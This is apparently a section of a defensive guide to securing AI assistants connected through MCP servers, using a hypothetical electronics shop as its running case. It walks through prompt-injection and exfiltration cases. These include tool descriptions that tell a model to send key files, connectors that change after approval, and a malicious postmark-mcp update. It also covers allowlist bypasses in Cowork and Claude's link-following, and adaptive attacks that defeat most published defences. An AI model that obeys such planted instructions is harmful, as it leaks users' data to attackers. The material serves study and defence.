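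The developers of Flowise, another tool for building agents, followed Anthropic's and LangChain's recommendation by allowing only certain commands and removing special characters. OX got past this in one step, because one of the allowed commands can run other commands. CSO Online's *RCE by design* reports the same weakness in Upsonic, a framework for agents. Checking input is therefore harder than Anthropic's answer suggests. But one of OX's own proposals, building a list of allowed commands into the SDKs, would have the same weakness. Many local servers start through Python or similar general-purpose programs, so the list would have to include programs that can do almost anything or else block a lot of legitimate servers.

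OX's better proposal was that developers write the complete commands in advance and let users only choose among them. This would have protected LangFlow and Letta, because a visitor could have selected a server but not written a command. It suits desktop applications less well, since their users want to add servers the developer doesn't know about. OX also suggested a setting that developers would have to switch on before using commands from outside. This would make the risk visible to anyone reviewing the code, but it would not block an attack, and some developers would switch it on without thinking.

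The size of the problem is uncertain. OX's figure of 150 million downloads includes repeated downloads and applications that give outsiders no access to the command. OX estimates that up to 200,000 servers are vulnerable, but it found about 7,000 that were publicly accessible. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, cites a late-April scan that found 12,520 MCP services on the public internet but did not test them for this flaw. The commands OX ran on six live platforms are much firmer evidence than any of these totals.

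No patch to MCP could make it safe to run a stranger's command, so calling this a vulnerability in the protocol is misleading. Still, so many teams made the same mistake that a safer default seems worth its modest drawbacks, and a warning in a policy document is a poor substitute. By the time OX published, the decision was no longer Anthropic's alone, because it had donated MCP to a Linux Foundation body in December 2025, as Tom's Hardware reports.

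### What the July 2026 revision changed

MCP's next revision came out on July 28, 2026. The official list of changes from the previous version, *Key Changes* (Model Context Protocol, 2026), includes no change to how clients start local servers. It also lists no new requirement for every remote server to check who is calling. Such a requirement would have addressed the missing logins that Akamai found.

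The main change was to remove sessions. Previously, a client and a server began with an introductory exchange, and the server could then use a session number to recognise later requests. Now each request carries the protocol version and the client's capabilities, so any copy of a server can answer it. A company running ten copies no longer has to send each user back to the same one. The Model Context Protocol (2026) announcement gives reliability and scale as the reasons for the change.

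Some servers still need to keep track of earlier steps. If a customer's return takes three tool calls, the shop's server can create a handle, such as a case number, and the model includes it in each later call. The session number used to be sent outside the conversation, but the handle is ordinary text in the prompt. Planted instructions could make the model reveal the handle or use one the attacker supplied.

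Kale argues that a stolen handle is "a valid credential", but this is true only if the server accepts the handle as proof of identity, which MCP's guidance forbids. The guidance also recommends random handles, because anyone with handle 4821 can guess 4822, and it recommends tying each handle to the user who logged in, so that the server rejects it when an attacker presents it. But servers are not required to tie handles to users, and the client cannot see whether they do.

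The revision does tighten login. A client may deal with many login services, and a malicious service could trick it into handing over a code that a legitimate one issued. Clients must now check the login service's name when the response includes it, and must not reuse one service's credentials with another. But the revision only advises services to include their name, and the check does nothing when a legitimate service leaves it out.

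Servers also have a new way to request user input during a task. The server replies that it needs more information, and the client repeats the call with the user's answer. Supabase, a database company, plans to use this to confirm queries that would delete data. Each developer decides which actions require user input.

The revision also deprecates Roots, an MCP feature through which a client told a server which folders to work in. Roots will keep working for at least a year, but new software should not adopt it. One suggested replacement is to name the folder in the tool call. The flaw in Anthropic's Git server was that it trusted this argument, so developers who follow the suggestion have to check the folder in each call against the folders the user has allowed.

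## Reviewing connectors and tracking changes after approval

The flaws in the previous section were mistakes. A developer can also build a harmful connector on purpose, or add harmful code to one that people already use. Suppose the electronics shop wants a connector that sends order confirmations through Postmark, an email delivery service. Before approving one, someone at the shop should answer five questions:

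- Who publishes it? Anyone can put "Postmark" in a package's name, so the safest starting point is a link on Postmark's own site.
- What does its code do? The shop can read the code of a local server or pay someone to do so, but a remote server's code stays with its operator.
- Which rights does it request? Sending confirmations requires permission to send email, but not to read the mailbox.
- Where does the data go? The operator may pass it on to other companies.
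- What text does it add to the model's prompt? Its tool descriptions are part of this text.

Any of these answers can change after the shop approves the connector.

### Open registries and reviewed directories

Anyone can publish a package on npm, the main JavaScript index, or on PyPI. The official MCP Registry is similarly open. It stores information about servers but not their code, and checks only that publishers control the name they use. According to Vaquill, a publisher proves control by logging in to GitHub or adding a record to a web domain. Vaquill searched the registry for "legal" on October 12, 2026 and found 65 servers that nobody had vetted.

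The MCP Registry tells users to "assume minimal-to-no moderation". Its maintainers remove malware and spam when they learn of them, but leave servers with security vulnerabilities in place. GitLab's *Advisories for Golang/Github.com/Modelcontextprotocol/Registry package* describes a 2026 flaw in the registry's ownership check for servers packaged as container images. If the site hosting the image was limiting requests, the registry accepted the server without checking ownership.

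OpenAI and Anthropic run directories with more review. OpenAI's *Remote MCP server review requirements* requires publishers to verify their identity and supply test cases. OpenAI may use automated scans or manual review, and it rejects connectors that return types of personal data not disclosed in their privacy policy. Anthropic accepts submissions from anyone on a paid Claude plan. It scans each server automatically and by default lists it with a "Community" label. Some connectors later get a closer review, in which reviewers test every tool, and a "Verified" label. Anthropic warns that verification "isn't a security audit".

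| | MCP Registry | ChatGPT directory | Claude directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check before listing | Control of the name | Publisher's identity, then automated or manual review | Automated scan, plus tests of each tool for the Verified label |
| New or changed tool | No check | Waits for automated checks | Available once the developer deploys it |
| Change to the server's code only | No check | Takes effect at once | Takes effect at once |

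Under OpenAI's earlier rules, tool names and descriptions were "locked for safety" at publication, and any change required a new submission. A developer quotes these rules in *Widget uri versioning and app resubmission*, a thread on the company's forum. Now OpenAI periodically fetches each server's tool list. Users cannot call a new tool, such as one for deleting files, until it passes automated checks, and ChatGPT keeps a tool's old description until the new one passes.

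Anthropic lets developers change a listed server's tools without resubmitting it. According to an older version of its instructions, *Manage your listing after publishing*, there is "no scheduled re-review", although the company's April 2026 directory policy mentions ongoing reviews. Developers have to wait for a reviewer to change a connector's display name but not to add a tool that deletes files, even though the new tool matters more to a customer worried about security.

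Both companies also rely on labels that developers attach to their tools. Anthropic says Claude can run a tool labelled read-only without asking the user each time, but always asks before running one labelled destructive. A wrong label can therefore remove a safeguard. OpenAI lists labels that do not match a tool's behaviour as a common reason for rejection. Anthropic rejects any tool that combines reading and writing, so that an assistant can treat the two differently.

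### Instructions in a tool's description

A connector can itself be the source of an indirect prompt injection, though these attacks usually arrive in content that the connector fetches. In *MCP Security Notification* (2025), the security company Invariant Labs describes a server it built with a tool that supposedly added two numbers. The tool's description also contained instructions for the model to read files holding login keys and pass their contents to the tool in an extra text field.

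The researchers connected the server to Cursor, a coding assistant. When a user asked the model to add numbers, it read the files and sent them to the server as one of the tool's arguments. Cursor asked for approval first, but its dialog did not show the full contents of that argument, so the user approved what looked like an addition.

In the second experiment, Cursor was also connected to a trusted server that could send email. The description of the hostile server's adding tool claimed that all email had to go to a different address for technical reasons. When the user asked for an email to a named person, the model called the trusted tool with the attacker's address. The attack works without any call to the adding tool because the host puts the descriptions from every connected server into the same prompt, so text from one server can change how the model uses another. A log of tool calls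 would have shown only the trusted tool, with the wrong recipient.

These experiments show that the attack is possible, but Invariant Labs did not report how often it worked, and the models dated from early 2025. A reviewer who read the full descriptions would easily have caught both attacks. A tool that adds numbers does not need login keys, and Anthropic's current rules forbid descriptions that contain hidden instructions or interfere with other tools.

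Reading a server's description once, at approval, is not enough, because the server can send a different one later. Invariant Labs calls this a "rug pull". *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a guide from the US National Security Agency, describes how researchers demonstrated the switch on an assistant connected to WhatsApp. A hostile server presented a harmless description at installation and replaced it after the second use. The assistant then exposed the user's messages.

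### One added line in postmark-mcp

In September 2025 the security company Koi found that an npm package called postmark-mcp was copying users' emails to its publisher. Koi described it as the first malicious MCP server seen in real use. The publisher had taken code from Postmark's GitHub project and released it on npm under the same name. Postmark said it was not involved and had not published its own server on npm before the incident.

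The package worked normally for 15 versions. Version 1.0.16 added one line of code that blind-copied every outgoing email to the publisher. It was released on September 17, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package*. If the shop had used that version for order confirmations, the publisher would have received each customer's name and purchases.

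The assistant asked the tool to send an email, the tool sent it, and the model received an ordinary success message. No defence against prompt injection would have helped, because the attack did not involve misleading the model. A firewall that blocks unknown sites would probably have missed the theft too, because the copies left through Postmark's own service. The outgoing mail logs contained evidence, and both companies advised users to check them.

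The number of victims is unknown. Koi reported 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that a fifth were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were losing 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. ThaiCERT put total downloads before removal at just over 1,643. The two download figures are consistent only if almost all the downloads came within about a week. Download counts are also a poor measure of how many people use a package, so Koi's estimate is little more than a guess. The publisher later deleted the package from npm, but this did not remove it from computers where it was already installed.

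A code review before approval would have missed the added address if the reviewer had looked at an earlier version. Comparing version 1.0.16 with the previous one would have revealed it, since it was in plain view. Checking the publisher would have worked from the start, because Postmark's documentation did not list the package.

### Six weeks of changes to approved connectors

Hostile updates are rare among known cases, but ordinary updates are frequent. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* tracked 2,517 live connectors from mid-May to the end of June 2026 and found changes in 931 of them, or 37%.

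| Change | Number |
|---|---|
| Tools added to existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Tool descriptions rewritten | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed what input they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Connectors that changed the address they communicate through | 50 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools for writing | 21 |
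| Tools relabelled from read-only to able to write | 12 |

The title's figure of one change every nine minutes covers all the connectors together. That rate would mean about 6,700 changes in six weeks, or an average of fewer than three per connector. But PromptArmor recorded 310 changes at Datadog, a monitoring service, and none at most of the others.

Over the course of the study, Dropbox's connector grew from eight tools, three of which could write, to 24 tools, ten of which could write. OpenAI had marked four of the 24 as destructive, meaning they could do something irreversible, such as deleting or overwriting a file. The connector had also begun adding instructions to the model's context.

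The number of permission scopes rose from zero to eight, but this probably overstates the change. A connector with three write tools must already have had some permissions, so the zero may only mean that Dropbox had not listed them where PromptArmor looked.

Suppose the shop had approved this connector in mid-May so that staff could search suppliers' price lists. By July an assistant might have been able to delete those lists, depending on the shop's settings and the permissions it had granted. Dropbox had a legitimate reason to build these tools, since customers want assistants that can organise files. But the shop had assessed the risk of an assistant misreading a price list, and a planted instruction could now do more damage than that.

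The 283 connectors that began adding instructions also have an innocent explanation. OpenAI's *Plugin UI changelog* shows that ChatGPT only started reading such instructions in May 2026, and some servers may already have been sending them to other assistants. The instructions apply to a whole server and can, for example, give the order in which to call its tools. PromptArmor says most connectors use them to help the assistant work better.

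Some useful instructions carry a risk. The connector for Aleph told the model to submit feedback whenever a tool returned wrong or incomplete results. The developer presumably wanted to fix faults, but the feedback could include the confidential data the user was working on. A filter that looks for obvious attacks might allow this instruction, even though a company handling payroll data might want to block it.

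PromptArmor sells connector monitoring, so it benefits if customers find these numbers alarming. Its counts also do not separate changes that OpenAI had reviewed from changes that nobody had reviewed. They are still good evidence that approvals go out of date quickly. The NSA independently reached the same conclusion, saying that a trusted MCP server can often gain new capabilities or access to more data without anyone's approval.

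### Connectors that may use a second AI service

Data can also travel further than the shop expects. For *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI*, PromptArmor reviewed all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and judged that 189 had tools likely to send requests to another AI service. Those tools made up 386 of the 7,517 reviewed, or about 5%. PromptArmor assessed how likely each tool was to do this and did not report observing the traffic, so the title is stronger than the evidence.

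Zoom's connector had one such tool, for searching meetings in plain language. According to PromptArmor, a query could go to any of twelve companies that process data for Zoom's AI features. If a manager at the shop asked Claude to find the meeting about an employee's illness, the question could reach a company the shop had never assessed.

Many of the flagged tools perform familiar tasks, such as the 85 in the second-largest group, which search by meaning and so normally need an embedding model. A shop that already stores its meetings with Zoom may have accepted this processing in its contract, but it should check whether the contract covers the AI features, where the data goes and how long each company keeps it. The provider can also replace the underlying model without changing the connector's tools, so a record of tool changes would not show the replacement.

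### How far each remedy goes

The three main cases call for different remedies.

| Remedy | Description changed after approval | postmark-mcp | Dropbox's new tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pinned version | Works for a local server | Works if pinned before 1.0.16 | Not available for a remote server |
| Tool list frozen at approval | Works | Fails, because the tools looked the same | Works |
| Renewed consent | Works if users see the full text | Fails | Works if new tools trigger it |
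| Narrow scopes | Limit the damage | Fail, because the tool had to send email | Block any action outside the scope |
| Signed publisher | Fails | Works only if the shop checks whose signature it is | Fails |

Pinning means installing one exact version and staying on it until someone approves the next. It gives a firm time to compare the two versions, but it delays security fixes. A firm that had pinned an old version of Anthropic's Git server would still have the flaws that were fixed in December 2025. Firms that pin therefore need someone to read release notes and a faster way to approve urgent fixes.

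The shop can't pin a version of a remote server, but the assistant can freeze the tool list. Invariant Labs recommends storing a hash of each tool's description and checking it before the tool runs. Hashes also detect changed files in an index. OpenAI's directory similarly keeps the approved definition until an update passes. But it doesn't keep the server's code, so an operator could start copying emails without changing the description.

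Companies can be stricter than the directory. PromptArmor's *The Risks of Connectors in Your AI Applications* describes a ChatGPT setting that lets an administrator allow all new actions a connector gains, allow only those that read, or disable them. Disabling them would have kept Dropbox's new tools off until the shop had reviewed them. Allowing new read actions is more convenient but still risky, because a search sends its query to an outside service, and a model under an attacker's influence could put confidential text in that query.

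Renewed consent means asking the user or administrator to approve a connector again after it changes. If every change required this, people would soon approve without reading. At the average rate in PromptArmor's study, an organization with ten connectors would have a 1 − 0.63¹⁰ ≈ 99% chance of at least one change in six weeks, assuming the connectors change independently. The chance that one of the ten would go from read-only to having write access is only about 8%. A reasonable compromise would be to ask again about new write tools, wider scopes, new server addresses and new instructions, and only log the rest.

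Narrow scopes are the most dependable of these measures because the service enforces them regardless of what the connector's description or code contains. If the shop grants Dropbox's connector only the right to read, a new deletion tool will fail when the model calls it. Some services do not offer narrow enough scopes. The NSA describes a GitHub connector whose users had to grant access to all their repositories, public and private. Planted text could then make an assistant copy private material into a public repository.

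Signatures show who published a package and whether anyone has altered it since. The person behind postmark-mcp was its real publisher, so a valid signature on version 1.0.16 would not have shown that it was safe. The signature would have helped only if the shop had noticed that it did not belong to Postmark.

### Advice from OWASP, NIST and cyber agencies

OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers 1.0* in November 2025. The guide recommends running connectors in a confined environment, granting as few rights as possible and keeping a person involved in oversight. OWASP also maintains a list of the ten main MCP risks. Nordic APIs' *Guide to the OWASP MCP Top 10* recommends protecting against hostile packages by fixing versions, checking signatures and using a private registry of approved components. A private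 registry would suit a large company better than the shop, which could keep a short list of approved connectors and versions instead.

NIST, the US standards agency, began an AI Agent Standards Initiative in February 2026, according to Cycode's *OWASP MCP Top 10*. A firm choosing connectors now will get more practical help from OWASP and the national cyber agencies.

In its May 2026 guide, the NSA advises organisations to choose MCP projects that are still maintained and to put them through their strictest code audit. It also advises them to keep an inventory of every server and its version, log each tool call with its exact arguments, and restrict which outside addresses the servers can reach. For private data, the NSA prefers local servers. A firm can inspect and pin a local server's code, but the server normally runs with all the user's privileges, so this advice is safe only if the firm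 also follows the NSA's recommendation to confine each server to the files and networks it needs.

The same month, six agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom issued joint guidance, *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). It warns against checking permissions only when a system starts. In one of its scenarios, a company gives a scheduling component broad access without a thorough review. An attacker takes over the component, and the agent keeps relying on the old approval, which lets the attacker reach customer accounts and refunds. Checking permissions at every call would catch access that the company had since withdrawn, but not overly broad access that it had never revisited.

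The agencies also advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Few companies that connect an assistant to their mailboxes are likely to follow this advice strictly. The shop could follow it in part by letting the assistant look up deliveries on its own and having a person handle refunds.

### Hostile text through a well-vetted connector

A connector can pass every check and still deliver an attack, because its developer did not write the content it fetches. Google's mail connector has a known publisher and accurate tool descriptions, but it also returns emails sent by strangers. PromptArmor lists similar routes into other common connectors. Anyone can send a calendar invitation with text in its description, outside contributors can comment on code, and customers can fill in web forms that end up in sales records.

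PromptArmor gives an example with two legitimate connectors, one for reading a company's internal Confluence pages and one for answering customers through Zendesk, a help-desk service. A customer files a ticket with a hidden instruction that makes the assistant read an internal page and post its contents as the reply. The company can prevent this by keeping internal pages out of the assistant that answers tickets. Reviewing either connector more closely would not help.

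Directories cannot check in advance what a connector will return after approval, because some of that content, such as a new email, does not exist yet. OpenAI's rules let live tool results reach ChatGPT without a new review. The NSA therefore recommends treating every tool's output as untrusted, even when the tool itself has passed a security review.

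## Defences in the model and limits on what it may do

An assistant that treats every tool's output as untrusted still has to read that output. The electronics shop's assistant, for example, cannot answer a complaint without reading it. Some developers try to make the model better at ignoring instructions in retrieved text. Others assume that the model will sometimes follow those instructions, and restrict what it can do when that happens.

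### Marking passages and ranking their sources

The easiest defence to add is to show the model which text it should not obey. In spotlighting, the software adds special markers to the prompt and tells the model what they mean. Google's version puts the markers into untrusted text such as emails, according to The Hacker News' *Google Adds Multi-Layered Defenses to Secure GenAI from Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025). Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the retrieved text, so that the request is the last thing the model reads.

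Both methods only add more text, which the model may ignore unless it was trained to take the markers into account. OpenAI's instruction hierarchy, from 2024, provides such training. It ranks the developer's rules above the user's requests, and both above anything a tool returns. The training examples contain conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to follow the higher one. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) note that this makes models more resistant to prompt injection, but that only someone who can train the model can use it. The shop has to rely on whatever training its supplier did.

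StruQ, short for "structured queries", reserves certain tokens for the boundary between instructions and data. The software deletes those tokens from incoming text, so an email cannot contain a fake boundary. The developers then train the model on examples that have an instruction planted in the data and a correct answer that ignores it. SecAlign trains the model on pairs of replies to the same input, making the reply that does the user's task more likely and the reply that follows the planted instruction less likely.

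Training can make a model respect these boundaries more often, but it does not guarantee that the model always will. Willison describes research from June 2026 by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who found that models judge where a passage came from partly by its style. Text that imitates a model's private reasoning can gain some of the authority of that reasoning, whatever tags surround it. When the researchers reworded attacks that used this imitation, without changing their meaning, the average success rate fell from 61% to 10%. An email's style can therefore partly override the markers around it.

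### Detectors beside the model

A detector is a separate, usually small model that reads retrieved text before the main model does. Its developers train it on harmless text and known attacks. It scores each passage, and the software withholds any that score above a threshold. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more harmless passages.

Ahmed and colleagues combined a detector for users' messages with source labels for retrieved documents and a check on the finished answer. This cut the average attack success rate from 71.4% to 11.3% across GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B, all older models. The combination beat the best single layer by 27.3 percentage points. It also blocked 4.8% of harmless inputs. At that rate, a shop that receives 1,000 harmless messages a day would lose about 48 of them or have to check them by hand.

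These figures come from 5,080 prepared samples. An attacker who knew how the system worked could write new ones to suit it.

### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when attackers do this to 12 defences, ten against prompt injection and two against jailbreaks, in which the user is the attacker. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but they had usually tested a fixed list of known attacks or a general-purpose search with little computing power.

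The new attacks worked in a loop. A program proposed several texts, scored how close each came to succeeding, kept the best and used them to write the next batch. In one version, a language model learned to write better attacks through reinforcement learning, which trains a model with rewards. Another used an evolutionary search in which a model rewrote the most promising texts. A third used the target model's internals to calculate changes to the text. The researchers also ran an online competition with more than 500 participants.

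| Defence | Method | Result of the adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Markers in the prompt | Above 95% |
| Prompt sandwiching | Repeats the user's request | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Training with reserved tokens | Succeeded in every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Training on pairs of replies | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Detectors | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Detector | 71% |
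| Data Sentinel | Detector with a secret word | Bypassed in every case |
| MELON | Runs the task twice | 95% |

With fixed attacks, the rate had been as low as 1% for the two prompting methods and 2% for Meta SecAlign.

Data Sentinel and MELON rely on keeping something secret from the attacker. Data Sentinel asks a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the incoming text, and flags the text if the model fails. The successful attacks redefined the task instead of replacing it, so the model still repeated the word. MELON runs the task normally, then again with a request for a summary in place of the user's request. If the model makes the same tool call both times, the retrieved text probably caused it. An attacker who knew about the second run could write an instruction that applied only in the first. Even without that knowledge, the search for a working attack succeeded 76% of the time.

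Many of the winning texts made the harmful action look routine by describing it as company policy or as a step to complete before the user's task. A detector without access to the shop's policies cannot reliably recognise a false one, and a stricter threshold would also block real ones.

On a subset of the tests, the human participants together broke every defence, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. A defence that passes an automated test can therefore still fail against people.

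The attackers had as much computing power as they needed, and the attack on the detectors used each detector's confidence score. A stranger writing to the shop would lack these advantages, so a success rate above 90% does not mean that 90% of hostile emails would work. The benchmarks also differed between defences, so PIGuard's 71% does not prove that it is the best of them. Nasr and colleagues still consider detectors useful against unsophisticated attacks.

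They argue that testing can't prove a defence safe, and that developers should try hard to break their own work and make it easy for others to try. Others have begun to adopt this standard. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September, cites the paper when it cautions against relying on fixed lists of attacks. The card also includes results against an attacker that learns.

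### What current models score

These are recent results for models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. "Safeguards" means detectors and other protections specifically against injection.

| Model | Test | Attempts | Safeguards | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | 1 | Off | 0.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Gray Swan benchmark | Best of 15 | Off | 1.0% |
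| Claude Fable 5.1 | Learning attacker, coding | 200 per scenario | Off | 56.9% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Learning attacker, coding | 200 per scenario | On | 12.8% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Learning attacker, screen control | 200 per scenario | On or off | 0.07% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Web browsing | 10 per scenario | Off | 2.6% of attempts |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Web browsing | 10 per scenario | On | 0% |
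| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's indirect injection tests | Average per attempt | Not stated | 3.77% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Gray Swan benchmark | Not stated | Not stated | 0.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Gray Swan benchmark | Not stated | Not stated | 0% |

The security company Gray Swan built its benchmark with British and American government institutes and several model developers. The version Anthropic used has 1,804 attacks, selected from public competitions and applied in 37 scenarios. With 15 attempts, attackers succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 4.1% of screen-control cases, 0.3% of coding cases and none of the cases that used tools. A shop's mailbox connector belongs to this last group. Most of the other companies' models in Anthropic's comparison had rates between 24% and 53%. The lowest rate among them was 9.2%, for Gemini 3.7 Flash.

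The Gemini 4 figures come from Help Net Security's *Google says Gemini 4 Carbon beats its predecessors* (2026). Argon's 0.7% would be worse than Fable 5.1's result if it refers to one attempt, and better if it refers to 15. The rate also depends on which attacks the benchmark includes. Claude Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and 4.8% after Gray Swan added new attacks.

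OpenAI's figure is from August 2026, before the release of GPT-6 Astra. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks, in which the user typed the hostile instruction. Indirect attacks succeeded about 75 times as often, so a low failure rate on direct attacks doesn't mean that a company can safely connect a mailbox.

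How a model is used can matter more than which model it is. VentureBeat reports that in a coding test from February 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attacks without safeguards. When it controlled a screen, a single attack succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success in 200 attacks was 78.6%. Safeguards lowered the chance over 200 attacks to 57.1%.

Every successful attack behind Fable 5.1's 56.9% for coding was against an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic uses a separate classifier to stop Fable 5.1 from helping with cyberattacks, and this classifier passes suspicious requests to Opus 4.8. About 64% of the requests in this test went to the older model. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. The classifier therefore made the attacks in this test more likely to succeed, and a user who chose Fable 5.1 for its resistance would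 often have received Opus 4.8's instead. The comparison between the two models may overstate Fable 5.1's resistance, because the classifier did not choose at random which requests to pass on.

The stronger attacker had also trained on the same 40 scenarios that Anthropic used for the test. Anthropic calls this a highly permissive setup, because real attackers rarely know the exact target and they risk detection with each attempt. But if a company publishes its assistant, an attacker can set up a similar one and practise on it privately.

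### One per cent, a hundred times

Suppose a planted email has a 1% chance of working, and an attacker sends 100 of them. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37. The chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Sending one email to each of 100 shops gives the attacker the same chance of getting data from at least one of them as sending all 100 to a single shop. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of success, it takes about 1,000 emails to reach a 63% chance that at least one works, which is still a small number for a spammer.

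Real attempts are not fully independent. In November 2025, a single strong attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. If attempts were independent, at least one would succeed in 38% of cases after ten tries and 99% after 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%. Some scenarios were evidently much harder to attack than others, so repeated attempts on them achieved little. A formula that assumes independence overestimates the risk in such cases.

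Dependence can also make an attack worse. If many shops use the same model with similar prompts, a text that works on one will probably work on most of the others. The attacker can then search for one text that works and send it to all the shops, so the average success rate across all texts no longer matters much.

### CaMeL fixes the plan before reading the mail

Another approach is to assume that planted text may fool a model and to prevent that model from choosing actions. The best-known example is CaMeL, which researchers at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich published in March 2025. It builds on Willison's 2023 proposal to have one model plan and a separate one read untrusted text.

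Suppose a member of the shop's support staff writes, "Find out when order 3307 arrived. If that was within the last 14 days, email the customer a returns form."

1. A planning model receives only this request and a list of tools. It writes a short program that searches the mailbox for the delivery notice, extracts the date, compares it with today's, looks up the customer's address in the order record and sends the form.
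2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software and not a language model, runs the program. The search returns several emails, one of them from a stranger who has planted an instruction to send out the customer list. The planning model never sees these emails.
3. A second model reads the emails and returns the delivery date. It cannot call any tools, and the interpreter accepts only a date from it.
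4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with who may see it. The date came from an email that an outsider could have written, and the address came from the shop's own records. A value calculated from others inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the shop's rules. One rule might allow returns forms to go only to addresses from the order record. If a value breaks a rule, the interpreter blocks the call or asks the employee.

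The stranger's instruction fails because no step in the program sends the customer list, and the second model cannot add one. The defence works even if the attack goes undetected, so rewording the email would not help the stranger.

The labels help block a less obvious attack. If the employee had asked the assistant to take the customer's address from the email thread, the stranger could have supplied a false one without adding any steps. The label would mark the address as text from an outsider, and the rule would stop the assistant from sending the form there.

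CaMeL protects actions and the movement of data, but it does not make the content true. The stranger could still give a false delivery date, and the employee might then accept a late return. If the employee asks for a summary of the day's complaints, it can still contain the stranger's false link. For the same reason, CaMeL does little against the false returns policies described in the section on poisoned collections.

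CaMeL also completes fewer tasks. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks for agents, it solved 67% of tasks in the paper's first version and 77% in a revision a few months later, compared with 84% for an unprotected system. Even the revised version lost about one in twelve of the tasks the unprotected system could do. Somebody also has to write rules that are strict enough for the labels to offer protection, but not so strict that the employee gets constant requests for approval.

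Requests such as "Read this email and do what the customer asks" are the hardest, because the plan depends on text that the planning model is not allowed to see. Microsoft's FIDES, also from 2025, uses similar labels but lets the planning model keep working after the first tool call. It hides untrusted results from that model where possible, and limits the model's later actions if it has to read them. A 2026 extension of CaMeL to screen control has the planner write alternative branches in advance. Planted text still cannot add actions, but it might push the program into a branch that suits the attacker.

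### Read-only access, approved destinations and isolation

Simpler limits need no special interpreter. Read-only access is the easiest, because the outside service enforces it. Meta's support assistant lacked this limit, and in June 2026 Willison described how people took over Instagram accounts by asking it to link the accounts to a new email address. They needed no hidden text, because the assistant made the change on request. An assistant that could only read account details, or that passed such requests to a person, would not have let them take over the accounts.

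An assistant with read-only access can still leak data through links and search queries, so it also needs limits on where it can send data. OpenAI's Lockdown Mode, which reached personal ChatGPT accounts in June 2026, restricts outgoing requests with fixed rules. OpenAI states that planted text can still enter the conversation and distort an answer, but the mode is meant to stop an attacker from getting the data out. It also removes some features, and OpenAI's security chief recommends it for people at elevated risk, not for everyone.

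A list of approved destinations does not protect data if an attacker can receive it at one of them. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's assistant for office work, could connect only to certain sites, including Anthropic's own programming interface. PromptArmor showed in January 2026 that planted instructions could make Cowork upload the user's files there with the attacker's credentials, which let the attacker collect them. The email assistant Superhuman allowed images from a Google site that also hosts forms, so loading an image could submit private text to an attacker's form.

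Rules about web addresses can have similar gaps. Claude's web-reading tool opened only addresses that came from the user, from search results or from pages it had already read, and refused any that the model had composed. Ayush Paul showed that allowing links from pages could leak personal data. He built a website with a link for each letter of the alphabet, and Claude spelled out the user's name by following the links in turn. Anthropic then stopped the tool from opening links found on pages it had read.

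Isolation limits what one compromised session can affect. According to Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works*, Gemini browses and runs code in a separate virtual machine by default. For the shop, isolation could mean handling each support ticket in a fresh session with no shared memory, so that an instruction planted in one ticket could not affect the answer to the next. But a separate machine does not protect the mail if the session holds credentials for the whole mailbox.

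Shared storage can undo the separation. Cline, a coding assistant, used an AI agent to sort bug reports from the public. The agent had no credentials for publishing new versions of Cline, but Adnan Khan found that it shared a store of temporary files with the process that had them. An attacker could therefore use an instruction planted in a bug report's title to reach the credentials in two stages. Cline did not act quickly on the warning, and an anonymous attacker published an unauthorised version, which installed another AI program on users' computers but did no worse damage. Unlike the workplace leaks described earlier, this case involved a real attacker.

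### What people catch when they approve actions

Many products depend on human approval as a last check, but it can be unreliable. Anthropic tested it with 1,053 paid software developers, who were asked to approve a coding agent's actions during a session. At one point the test replaced an ordinary request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% refused it.

Anthropic used the result to support auto mode, in which a classifier decides whether each action fits the user's request. The classifier would have blocked 89% of the same commands, far more than people did. But those people had already approved a series of harmless requests. A shop employee who is asked to approve one €900 refund a week may read the request more carefully.

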